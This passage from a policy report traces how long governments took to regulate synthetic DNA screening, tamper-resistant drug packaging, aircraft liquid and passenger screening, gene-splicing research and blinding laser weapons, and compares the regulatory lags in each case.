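Nonbinding rules achieved a good deal in those years. Large suppliers adopted similar checks and a shared database of regulated pathogens, even though they compete fiercely on price and delivery time. Diggans and Leproust (2019) report in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) alert one another to worrying orders, so that a refused buyer can't just go to another member. Members also agreed not to make any sequence whose closest match is smallpox. Major Chinese suppliers such as BGI joined, although China has no national screening policy. An American statute would not have covered all of their business.

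The protocol could not bind companies that did not join it. According to Mehta and Hopkins, major suppliers commonly screened orders by 2024, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Diggans and Leproust, who worked at the large supplier Twist Bioscience, explain that much of the cost of screening is fixed, because software raises false alarms and someone with specialist training has to interpret them. As DNA gets cheaper, that cost becomes a larger share of the price, and a small firm with thin margins does better by skipping screening.

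Outsiders could not easily tell how well the screening system of an International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) member worked, because each company kept the details private. Researchers who have tested suppliers since 2024 have found gaps in their screening, though the IGSC called one of the tests misleading.

Large DNA companies now ask for a law partly because they already pay for screening, and a legal requirement would impose the same cost on rivals that don't. Their support is convenient for legislators, but it is also self-interested. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules written around the biggest firms could shut out small competitors, and they suggest encouraging a market in screening services that small suppliers could buy.

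### Nine days in 2025

The funding condition finally came as part of AI policy. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed agencies to make screening a condition of research grants. The White House science office issued the resulting framework on April 29, 2024, and revised it that September. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* confirms that following the framework was a condition of federal life-science funding. From April 26, 2025, grant holders were to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed it.

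The framework was still in place on its start date. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* set out what suppliers had to do "starting April 26, 2025", and Rutgers University gave its researchers the same date. But President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January, which put the framework's status in doubt. On May 5, nine days after the start date, he signed an order directing agencies to revise or replace the framework.

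The requirement was therefore in force for nine days. There is no sign that any agency enforced it, and it is hard to see how one could have. Biden's order had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security for ways to test suppliers. Neither had delivered when the order was revoked, so the only evidence of compliance was a supplier's own declaration.

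Trump's order required the replacement by August 2025 and a strategy for research without federal money by November 2025. Neither had appeared by June 2026, when Epstein and colleagues reported confusion among scientists. Some believed that the 2023 guidance still applied, while others thought that the framework had cancelled it before the framework was itself cancelled. In July 2025, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation had already urged Congress to write the requirement into law. Its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned that "policy whiplash between administrations" would discourage companies from investing in screening.

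### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from "Adherent Suppliers". Its main demands appear in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit:

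- Suppliers must pass every order of 50 or more letters through a screening system that NIST has verified.
- They must verify customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years.
- A new benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorized, apart from limited offline use under set conditions.
- A research institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

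The most important change from 2024 is that the government will verify suppliers' screening instead of taking their word for it. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test both screening systems and suppliers. HHS will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* by CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance. Drew Endy of Stanford, who had advised the *Guardian*'s reporter in 2006, called the move to verification real progress, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*.

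The requirements phase in over 340 days, so they take full effect around October 11, 2027. That timetable looks optimistic, because NIST did not finish its specifications in almost 15 months under Biden's order and now has 11 months to do more. Its duties are also "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts the money is assured.

The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier that serves both grant holders and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but it doesn't have to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening. The rules for synthesizers apply only to new machines. Gronvall pointed out that many synthesizers are already in use, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them.

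It is also still an executive policy, so a later president could replace it as Trump replaced Biden's. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed it as a start but thought some of its key wording was vague. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on DNA security, called it a big step in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, but warned that new laboratory techniques and AI agents could make screening less dependable than they had hoped. Their goal is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, so they evidently think fewer do so now.

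### Customers without a federal grant

Only a law could require every American supplier to screen orders. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on January 29, 2026. It would cover every supplier that sells to US customers and provide for audits and adversarial testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The Commerce Department would draw up the list of sequences to screen for. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

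Between the two bills, on June 3, researchers, technologists and former officials published a letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory "this session". GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces the text. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from FAI, one of the organizers, lists signatories including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American DNA companies. Three weeks later, Senator Jon Ossoff quoted the letter when he wrote to the White House science office (Ossoff, 2026).

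Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both expire with the current Congress in early January 2027. NTI already suggests that sponsors merge them and aim to pass the combined bill early in the next Congress.

| Measure | Who would have to screen, or is asked to | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Issued November 5, 2026; full force due October 2027 |
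| S. 3741 | All suppliers to US customers | Introduced January 29, 2026; not law |
| H.R. 10197 | Suppliers in interstate and foreign commerce | Introduced August 31, 2026; not law |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed December 16, 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK guidance | Suppliers, with advice for customers | Published October 8, 2024; voluntary |

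The European proposal is the toughest of these. Member states would audit suppliers, and a company that broke the rules could pay up to 5% of its annual worldwide revenue. Britain's guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023 and is not enforced. A European or American law would also affect foreign suppliers, which would have to comply to sell there. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US makes 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases, and they think a law covering the whole US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders.

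### Whether know-how is the real barrier

Some scientists have doubted for years that access to DNA matters much. Turning DNA into a virus takes tacit knowledge, skill that people learn at the bench and can't fully write down. A novice who ordered a perfect sequence and received it would probably still fail. A skilled attacker might not need to order anything, since there are other ways to get a pathogen. On this view, screening mostly creates an appearance of safety, and the useful oversight comes from universities' existing safety committees.

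The record so far is consistent with that view. Nobody is known to have attacked with ordered DNA in more than 24 years, although screening was voluntary and patchy for most of that time. But the lack of known attacks could also mean that screening by the large firms deterred people, or that very few people wanted to try.

The usual reply is that the knowledge barrier is falling. More people acquire the relevant skills each year, and the horsepox work showed that experts can misjudge what is feasible. The signatories of the open letter add that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields. They concede that the evidence about the present threat is "genuinely mixed", and answering a question about a procedure correctly does not demonstrate the ability to carry it out. Still, they see a real possibility that AI will weaken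 the barrier, and a government that waited for proof would not act until something close to an attack had occurred.

Another weakness in the sceptics' case is that the need for know-how stops beginners but not trained scientists. The FBI concluded that an Army microbiologist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He had the skill, but he also had anthrax in his laboratory and did not need to order DNA, so the case weakens the sceptics' point about skill but equally supports their point about other routes.

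These arguments favour screening, but screening alone is not enough. Gronvall, who once argued against stricter rules and later testified for Maryland's bill, calls it one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. A check that barely burdens legitimate buyers is worth having even if a lack of know-how stops most attackers. If the sceptics are right about the past, the long delay has done little harm so far, though not because of the policy.

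### The lags

The table gives the lags in years from July 2002. The harm lag is undefined because there is no harm date. If the first attack came in November 2030, the 2026 policy would have a harm lag of minus four years and would appear to show foresight.

| Binding rule | Demonstration lag | Implementation lag |
|---|---|---|
| US smallpox law, December 2004 | 2.4 | under 0.1 |
| US funding framework, April 2024 | 21.8 | 1.0 to its start date; never verified |
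| US national policy, November 2026 | 24.3 | 0.9 if on schedule |
| US law covering all suppliers, not yet passed | 24.4 so far | not started |
| EU Biotech Act, not yet adopted | 24.4 so far | not started |

The first official response to address DNA ordering was the draft guidance of November 2009, 7.4 years after the demonstration. The smallpox law came earlier, but it only set penalties for making one virus and had no provision for suppliers to check orders.

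The delay between the board's recommendation and its enforcement is more revealing, because the government had a workable proposal by December 2006. If the new policy meets its schedule, that delay will be 20 years and 10 months. The government took almost four years to produce voluntary guidance, then left it unchanged for 13 years. The remaining four years cover two attempts to impose a funding condition.

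Working out what to do took less than four and a half years, and the rest of the delay was spent doing it. Ignorance of the danger, the usual excuse for acting late, explains little of that later period. Officials had no attack to force a decision, and the industry's voluntary checks made the matter seem less urgent. If the 2024 framework had stayed in place, the delay would have been 18 years and four months. Replacing it took another two and a half years but added the verification and penalties that the framework lacked.

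## Poisoned medicine and bombs on aircraft: rules within hours or weeks

In 1982 the US government took 37 days to require tamper-resistant packaging after someone poisoned bottles of Tylenol, a common painkiller. In 2006 it took a few hours to ban liquids from aircraft cabins. These cases show that the government can act quickly, though it took more than 20 years to regulate orders for synthetic DNA. The liquids ban seems fast only when counted from 2006, because a liquid bomb had killed an airline passenger almost 12 years earlier.

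### Seven deaths in Chicago

On September 29, 1982, a 12-year-old girl and a 27-year-old man in the Chicago suburbs took Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules and died within hours. The man's brother and sister-in-law, grieving at his house, took capsules for their headaches and died too. Cyanide in the capsules killed seven people in all, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020).

A committee file from the Alaska State Legislature (1983) reproduces the testimony that Arthur Hull Hayes, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave to Congress two weeks later. The poisoned capsules came from two factories, in Pennsylvania and Texas, but all the deaths occurred around Chicago within three days. Investigators concluded that someone had poisoned the capsules after they left the factories and had most likely put the tampered bottles back on shop shelves. The FDA and other agencies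 tested 1.7 million capsules and found one more poisoned bottle, still on sale in the Chicago area.

The manufacturer, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, first withdrew the affected batches. On October 5, after a Californian fell ill from capsules containing strychnine, it told shops nationwide to remove Tylenol capsules. According to HeinOnline, the recalled stock was worth $100 million. Nobody has been convicted of the murders.

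### How the FDA skipped the usual steps

A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule and considers public comments before issuing a final version, a process that can take years. The FDA published its final packaging rule on November 5, 1982, without proposing it first. It could do so because it already had two legal powers.

The FDA already had authority over packaging. The main federal drug law let it set manufacturing standards, and it required containers to protect drugs from foreseeable causes of contamination. It had never applied that requirement to tampering, which Hayes called "uncommon and sporadic". After the Chicago poisonings, the agency decided that good manufacturing practice now had to include protection against tampering, so it did not need a new statute.

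The other power came from the general law on how agencies make rules, which lets an agency skip the proposal if it has "good cause" to find that consulting the public first would be impracticable or against the public interest. The FDA argued that news coverage of each poisoning made another more likely. It invited comments for 30 days after publishing the rule instead of beforehand.

The FDA also chose among its legal powers with speed in mind. For a companion rule on contact lens solutions, which count as medical devices, it could have used a provision that required a proposal, advice from a committee and a hearing. It relied instead on other sections of the same act.

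The new regulation called for packaging that already existed. Hamm (1983), in *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*, notes that tamper-resistant packs had been around since the early 1900s, mostly to stop theft and sampling in shops. The FDA already required seals on eye products because shoppers had been using them in the store and putting them back.

### An industry that asked for a rule

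Drug companies' support for federal regulation helped a good deal. Cook County, which includes Chicago, passed an ordinance on October 4 requiring sealed containers for non-prescription drugs, and the city was considering its own. Companies that sold the same bottle nationwide could have faced different packaging laws in each state. They had also seen fear reduce sales. Tylenol's market share fell from 37% to 7%, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022), although it recovered to 30% within a year.

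The Proprietary Association, the manufacturers' trade group, set up an expert committee at the FDA's request. On October 14 the association's board recommended a national standard requiring each package to have a barrier or indicator that showed if someone had opened it, and a label telling buyers what to look for. Companies could choose the method, such as a shrink band, a blister pack or a foil seal. The FDA adopted this approach, and its rule overrode any differing state or local packaging requirements.

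The FDA also gave companies time to install machinery, some of which took up to two years to arrive. Capsules and liquids had to be in the new packaging from February 7, 1983, and tablets from May 5. Shops could sell their existing stock in the old packaging until February 1984.

The industry was less helpful when a proposal threatened a product. After further poisonings, the association fought attempts to legislate against capsules, according to Pink Sheet's *PA Forestalled Congressionally Mandated Ad Warnings for Aspirin Products in Lobbying Effort*.

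A comparison in Hamm's study suggests that both the shock of the murders and the industry's support mattered. From the early 1960s, the government tried to prevent children's deaths from swallowing medicines and household chemicals with publicity aimed at adults. It turned to child-resistant packaging only in 1970. The two problems had similar remedies and affected many of the same companies, but the children's deaths were accidents, spread over years and across the country.

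Congress took about a year to pass a criminal law. It approved a tampering offence in December 1982 as part of a wider crime bill, but President Reagan refused to sign the bill because of an unrelated provision on drug enforcement. Both houses passed a separate Federal Anti-Tampering Act in May 1983 and agreed on a final text at the end of September, according to the U.S. Congress' record of the *Federal Anti-Tampering Act* (1983). The act became law on October 13. Illinois could already prosecute the poisoner for murder, so the act mattered mainly because it gave federal authorities a serious charge of their own.

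### What the packaging rule cost and achieved

The FDA expected its rule to affect about 2 billion packages a year and to cost one or two cents for each, or $20 million to $40 million annually, plus a one-time $5 million to $10 million for new labels. The Proprietary Association predicted two to ten cents a package. Hamm surveyed companies in 1983 and found that their costs had risen considerably less than the prices their customers paid.

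*Cyanide, Tylenol and How Free Markets Make You Safer*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, gives a later and much higher figure of about $500 million in total industry spending. The group argues that companies acted because customers demanded safer packaging, years before the government required it. It dates the FDA rule to 1989, but that is the year of an amendment. The FDA published the original rule on November 5, 1982, six days before Johnson & Johnson unveiled its new Tylenol packaging. The group is partly right, because the FDA expected most manufacturers to change their packaging without being told to. The rule's main effect was probably to bring in the reluctant companies and replace differing local laws.

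Poisonings continued despite the new packaging. In 1986 a woman in Westchester County, New York, died after taking a Tylenol capsule containing cyanide, and Johnson & Johnson replaced its capsules with solid caplets. That same year Stella Nickell, in Washington state, put cyanide in Excedrin capsules to kill her husband for the insurance money. She also killed a stranger to make the deaths look like random tampering. In 1988 she became the first person convicted under the 1983 act.

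The FDA tightened its requirements for capsules in 1989 and took the final step in 1998, when it required makers to seal each capsule (FDA 1998). The first rule after the Chicago murders took five weeks, but the protections for capsules, the product used in the murders, took 16 years to complete.

The original rule also set no performance test for packages. Child-resistant closures must pass set trials, whereas tamper-resistant packaging only had to give "visible evidence" of tampering, which Hamm considered a matter of personal judgement. Hugh Lockhart, a packaging professor at Michigan State University, told Packaging World that the public rarely notices tampering even when it is obvious. It is hard to say how many would-be poisoners the seals deterred, but they made the crime harder to commit unnoticed and cost pennies per bottle.

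### The trial run in 1994

On December 11, 1994, a bomb exploded on Philippine Airlines Flight 434 to Tokyo. It killed a Japanese passenger and wounded ten others, but the pilots landed safely. Ramzi Yousef, who had helped bomb the World Trade Center in 1993, was planning to destroy 11 American airliners with liquid explosives. The Seattle Times' *Terrorist Plot Targeted 11 US Airliners in Day* (1995) reported that Philippine authorities considered the Flight 434 bombing a practice run. Police discovered the plan on January 6, 1995, after an accidental chemical fire in the group's Manila apartment.

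The plot was front-page news within months. U.S. airlines temporarily tightened security on Pacific routes, but most passengers elsewhere could carry drinks and toiletries aboard much as before. Officials may have thought the arrests had removed the danger. Checkpoint equipment also could not reliably tell dangerous liquids from harmless ones, so the only sure rule would have been a ban on liquids, which would have been unpopular.

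### The ban of August 2006

On the night of August 9–10, 2006, British police arrested a group suspected of planning to bomb several airliners flying from Britain to the United States. The plotters meant to carry aboard liquid explosives disguised as drinks. By morning the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had banned liquids and gels from aircraft cabins, with exceptions for baby formula and medicines. Britain went further and briefly banned almost all hand luggage.

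In the Department of Homeland Security's *Remarks by Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff* (2006), Kip Hawley, then head of the TSA, said that a change at checkpoints normally took about four weeks and that this one had taken "a little bit more than four hours". The agency could move that fast because it held the same kind of emergency authority it later used after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

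The full official response took longer than those four hours, however. Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, said investigators had learned within the previous two weeks that the plotters were targeting the United States. An earlier ban could have alerted the suspects, so officials had good reason to wait for the arrests.

At the same press conference Chertoff compared the plot with the one from the 1990s against about 11 airliners, which he called "well publicized". A news report the next day, Goldsmith and Chakravarty's *Liquid Explosives in Foiled UK Plot Expose Gaps in Security* (2006), described liquid explosives as a new focus in the war on terror. They were new only as a priority. Two start dates give very different lags for the same ban:

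- **From the British arrests:** a few hours.
- **From the bomb on Flight 434:** December 11, 1994 to August 10, 2006, which is 4,260 days, or 11.7 years.

Even the longer figure may understate the lag. In November 1987, North Korean agents destroyed a Korean Air airliner with a bomb that included liquid explosive, killing 115 people. Measured from that attack, the lag is 18.7 years.

### How long the liquid limits lasted

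The complete ban lasted 47 days. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Adjusts to UK Bomb Plot, Bans Liquids* (2007), passengers could again carry liquids through American checkpoints from September 26, 2006, but only in small containers. Each could hold up to 3.4 ounces (100 millilitres), and all of them had to fit in one clear bag. The European Union adopted a similar limit that November.

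Chertoff had presented the original ban as a way to gain time to adjust screening. That took almost two decades, because airports needed scanners that could examine liquids inside a bag. Edinburgh and Birmingham airports began allowing containers of up to two litres in July 2025, and Heathrow followed in January 2026. The American limit still applied in early 2026, although the homeland security secretary had said in July 2025 that it might change.

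It is difficult to tell whether the limits prevented an attack. No liquid bomb is known to have brought down an airliner since 2006, but none is known to have done so between 1994 and 2006 either, before the limits existed. The British plot was serious, and in 2009 a London jury convicted three of the men of conspiring to blow up airliners. Intelligence and police work had stopped them before they reached an airport.

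Nobody has a good figure for the total burden on passengers. American checkpoints screened about 900 million people in 2024, and if sorting out liquids took each of them 20 seconds, together they lost 5 million hours that year.

### Shoes and hijackers

On December 22, 2001, Richard Reid tried to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami. Passengers and crew overpowered him. American airports began checking some shoes within days, and screeners encouraged passengers to take them off, but the TSA did not require everyone to do so until August 2006, when it also introduced the liquids ban. The TSA dropped the shoe requirement for most passengers almost 19 years later, on July 8, 2025, citing better equipment and other layers of security.

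The US government made hijacking a crime within months but took far longer to adopt a rule to prevent it. On May 1, 1961, a man with a knife and a gun forced an American airliner to fly to Cuba. It was the first hijacking of a US airliner, though people had seized aircraft elsewhere since 1931. Congress made air piracy a federal crime that September. But airlines feared that searches would be expensive and drive customers away, and most passengers boarded unsearched for more than a decade. Hijackers seized well over a hundred American aircraft in that time.

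On November 10, 1972, three men hijacked a Southern Airways flight and threatened to crash it into a nuclear facility in Tennessee. Twenty-five days later, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to screen every passenger and carry-on bag, starting on January 5, 1973. Hijackings of American aircraft fell from more than two dozen in 1972 to almost none in 1973. Screening probably caused much of the drop, but in February 1973 the United States and Cuba also agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, who could then no longer count on refuge in Cuba, their favourite destination.

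### Rules fitted to the last attack

Critics usually say these fast rules are designed to stop the last attack. The security writer Bruce Schneier has argued that attackers respond to each new check by changing tactics. Airports looked for guns, and the hijackers of September 11 used small blades. Screeners then looked for blades, and Reid hid explosives in his shoes. On December 25, 2009, when the limits on both shoes and liquids were in force, a man tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. Every passenger still faced the delay and inconvenience of the earlier checks.

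There is a good case for acting quickly in the first days after a plot, because accomplices may still be free and publicity gives other people the idea. Chertoff mentioned both dangers in 2006, and the FDA had made the argument about copycats in 1982. On the morning of the liquids ban, Schneier (2006) accepted in *New Airline Security Rules* that the ban did not seem ridiculous as a short-term measure, given how little anyone knew about the plot. Closing off a proven method can also push attackers towards one they have practised less. The shoe and underwear bombs both failed, though luck and alert passengers contributed a lot.

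Schneier's criticism is much stronger against keeping a rule for two decades. An emergency order can take effect without consultation because delay is dangerous, but that reason weakens as officials learn more. Even so, the agency has little incentive to repeal the order. If it lifts a restriction and an attack follows, people will blame the agency, whereas keeping the restriction delays millions of travellers by only about a minute each time.

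A fast rule can also be broader than the attack that prompted it. The FDA's packaging standard applied to most non-prescription drugs, whatever the poison, and let manufacturers improve their designs. Passenger screening in 1973 covered all weapons, not just the ones hijackers had recently used. The limits on shoes and liquids each dealt with only one way of hiding a bomb, so an attacker could avoid them more easily.

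### The lags

The table gives lags in years, and the last column shows the time since the event that prompted each rule. It counts hijackings from the first American case in 1961.

| Binding rule | Demonstration lag | Harm lag | Implementation lag | Time since the prompting event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug packaging rule, November 1982 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 for capsules; 1.3 for all stock | 37 days |
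| Federal Anti-Tampering Act, October 1983 | 1.0 | 1.0 | under 0.1 | 1 year |
| Universal passenger screening, December 1972 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.1 | 25 days |
| Cabin liquids ban, August 2006 | 11.7 | 11.7 | under 0.1 | A few hours |
| Compulsory shoe removal, August 2006 | 4.6 | No harm date | under 0.1 | A few hours |

Only the Tylenol responses were quick by every measure, because, unusually, the first widely known attack was also the event that prompted them. In aviation, officials wrote the rules within hours or weeks of deciding to act, but they made that decision years after the method had become public. The powers they used in 1972 and 2006 did not depend on a new attack, but a focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible danger, made passengers willing to accept a search or give up a bottle of water.

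## Rules made before the first attack: gene splicing, blinding lasers and quantum code-breaking

Airport officials banned liquids in 2006 because police had uncovered a plot, but scientists or governments have occasionally acted without a plot or a victim to prompt them. American biologists asked for limits on gene splicing in 1974, and the government issued them in 1976. Diplomats banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. Since 2016 the US government has been replacing the codes that a large quantum computer could break, although nobody has built one.

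A rule made before any harm occurs looks effective, but the harm might never have come anyway. To judge whether acting early shortened a delay, one has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Each of these cases has a fairly close comparison on which to base that estimate.

### The pause on gene splicing

Gene splicing joins DNA from one organism to DNA from another. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He held off after another virologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread a tumour gene from person to person.

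The following year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a much easier method. They used an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and inserted foreign DNA into the gap. *E. coli* then copied the new gene every time it divided. They published the method in November 1973, which this report uses as the demonstration date.

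Boyer had already described the work at a conference that June. Attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks and, by a much narrower margin, to make their letter public. The academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that spliced in DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

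The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause. It held largely because so few people were able to ignore the letter. Few laboratories had the enzymes and plasmids, and several of their leaders had signed. Cohen sent his plasmid only to researchers who promised not to use it for the paused experiments. An American biologist who defied the letter would have risked losing their next NIH grant, and Britain's Medical Research Council told its own staff to stop.

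About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from February 24 to 27, 1975. Most were molecular biologists, with some lawyers and journalists. Not all of them wanted rules. Watson now thought the pause should end, and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that any recommendations would become law. On the evening before the final session, lawyers explained that scientists could be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill, which seems to have changed some minds. Participants agreed to lift the pause, match the precautions to the risk of each experiment, and keep a few experiments off limits.

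### What the 1976 guidelines required

The NIH issued its guidelines, which combined physical and biological containment, on June 23, 1976. Physical containment had four levels, from P1 (ordinary good practice at an open bench) to P4 (sealed cabinets and airlocks). Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The middle of its three levels required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to pass on the spliced DNA there. Riskier experiments needed higher levels, but a laboratory could sometimes make up for less of one kind of containment with more of the other.

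The guidelines banned six kinds of work. Scientists could not splice DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, or the genes for potent toxins such as botulinum. They could not release altered organisms into the environment, and they needed special permission to grow more than ten litres of them.

Researchers could not follow some of these rules at first, because suitably weakened bacteria barely existed. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent much of 1975 and 1976 making a strain that needed nutrients the human gut does not supply. The NIH certified the strain in December 1976.

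Institutions that broke the guidelines could lose their NIH funding. In 1977 a team in San Francisco destroyed bacteria it had made with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, lost federal grants for putting spliced DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. Private companies faced no such penalty, though most said they would comply. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, passed an ordinance in February 1977 that covered companies in the city. Members of Congress proposed more than a dozen bills to cover the whole country, but none passed.

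### Why the NIH relaxed them

The NIH loosened the guidelines substantially from January 1979, mainly because of new evidence, and by the early 1980s most gene-splicing experiments were exempt. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* had lived in culture for half a century and did poorly in the guts of volunteers. In a direct test of the feared accident, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

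Critics replied that the people interpreting this evidence wanted to get back to work, and that tests on one weak strain showed little about other microbes. Those concerns were reasonable in 1979, but gene splicing in thousands of laboratories has caused no known epidemic in five decades, so it is hard to argue that the NIH relaxed its rules too soon.

The NIH could change its guidelines easily because it didn't have to go to Congress and scientists were pressing it with data. The limits on liquids at airports lasted almost two decades, and airline passengers had no data to offer and nobody to offer it to. If one of the 1977 bills had become law, biologists would probably have worked under the 1976 precautions for much longer.

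### An accident, mostly, and not an attack

The scientists who signed the 1974 letter feared an accident. The organizers of the Asilomar meeting kept biological weapons off the agenda, partly because an international treaty banning them was about to take effect, as it did a month later.

The omission matters for anyone who cites Asilomar as a model for controlling attacks. Soviet scientists attended the meeting, but their government had recently set up Biopreparat, a secret programme that went on to use gene splicing to make pathogens more dangerous, in breach of the treaty. The guidelines depended on grants and professional reputation, which could restrain a Stanford professor but not a military laboratory outside Moscow. Their smaller benefit was to make it harder for someone inside an American university to do dangerous work unnoticed.

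Acting early clearly helped with timing, though. The NIH guidelines, enforced through research grants, came 2.6 years after the demonstration. The government could regulate synthetic DNA orders in much the same way, but took 21.8 years to do so. The pause on experiments that began in July 1974 probably explains much of the difference. Scientists couldn't do the experiments they wanted to do until there were guidelines, so they pressed for them. People ordering DNA in 2010 didn't have to wait for rules, so they lacked that reason to press for them.

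Judging by the later experiments, most of the forbidden work would have been safe, so there would probably have been no disaster in 1975 even without the rule. The early rule slowed biologists' work for a few years.

### A laser aimed at the eye

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure distances and guide bombs. A beam too weak to damage a uniform can destroy an eye, because the eye's lens focuses the light onto a tiny spot on the retina. The burn takes a fraction of a second, and doctors cannot repair it. If the beam is infrared, the victim can't see it and so doesn't blink.

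By the early 1990s several countries were developing weapons that could be used to blind people deliberately. The US Army had a rifle-mounted laser, which it described as a device for finding and disabling enemy optics, but soldiers would often have been looking through those optics. Early in 1995 the Chinese manufacturer Norinco showed a tripod-mounted laser, the ZM-87, at arms fairs, and its sales literature listed injuring enemy eyes among its uses. This report uses that as the demonstration date, which is generous to governments because the threat was already plain to specialists in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked other governments to consider a ban.

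The International Committee of the Red Cross did the preparatory work between 1989 and 1991, when it brought together eye surgeons, psychologists, lawyers and military officers to compare blindness with other war injuries. Soldiers often recover well from bullet wounds, but sudden permanent blindness leaves nearly everyone severely disabled. The Red Cross argued that a weapon meant to cause such blindness inflicts more suffering than any military purpose requires. In 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes, which made them harder to defend in public.

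The US Defense Department had resisted a ban on blinding lasers because it worried that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face a war crimes charge. It changed position on September 1, 1995, when Defense Secretary William Perry renounced lasers designed to blind permanently. The Army cancelled its rifle-mounted system that autumn. On October 13, a conference in Vienna adopted the ban as the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already limited weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The protocol came into force on July 30, 1998.

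### What the protocol permits

The protocol forbids states to use, or transfer to anyone, a laser weapon specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of its functions. States must also take feasible precautions to avoid blinding people with their other lasers. A good deal remains legal:

- building and storing a blinding laser, since the text covers only use and transfer;
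- dazzling people, so long as the weapon's design does not aim at permanent blindness;
- destroying cameras, sights and other optical equipment;
- blinding someone as a side effect of a legitimate use of a laser.

The definition refers to the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. A soldier looking through a magnifying sight gets much less protection, even though the sight gathers more light and so puts the soldier in the greatest danger. There are no inspections.

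More than 100 states have joined the protocol, including China in 1998 and the United States in 2009. No army is confirmed to have used a weapon designed to blind since the ban. In 1997 a Canadian pilot and an American naval officer reported eye injuries after photographing a Russian merchant ship from a helicopter off the coast of Washington state, but investigators could not establish that a laser on the ship was responsible. Dazzling people with lasers has become common. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser. If the laser was designed to blind only temporarily, the protocol probably did not forbid its use.

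The ban on blinding lasers does not cover private individuals, who now own most of the lasers that cause problems worldwide. Pilots in the United States reported more than 12,000 laser strikes in 2024, mostly from cheap hand-held pointers.

### Whether states gave anything up

Sceptics say that the blinding-laser ban was easy because the weapon was of little use. An army that can see a soldier well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. Governments kept every laser they wanted, including rangefinders and systems for damaging sensors. The richest militaries also had a selfish reason to agree, since a cheap weapon that could end the career of an expensively trained pilot would have helped their enemies more than themselves.

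Most of this is right, but it leaves out that actual programmes were cancelled. Weeks after the Pentagon changed its policy, the US Army cancelled a weapon that was close to deployment. Also, nobody knew in 1995 how useful blinding lasers would become once soldiers had trained with them and manufacturers had improved them.

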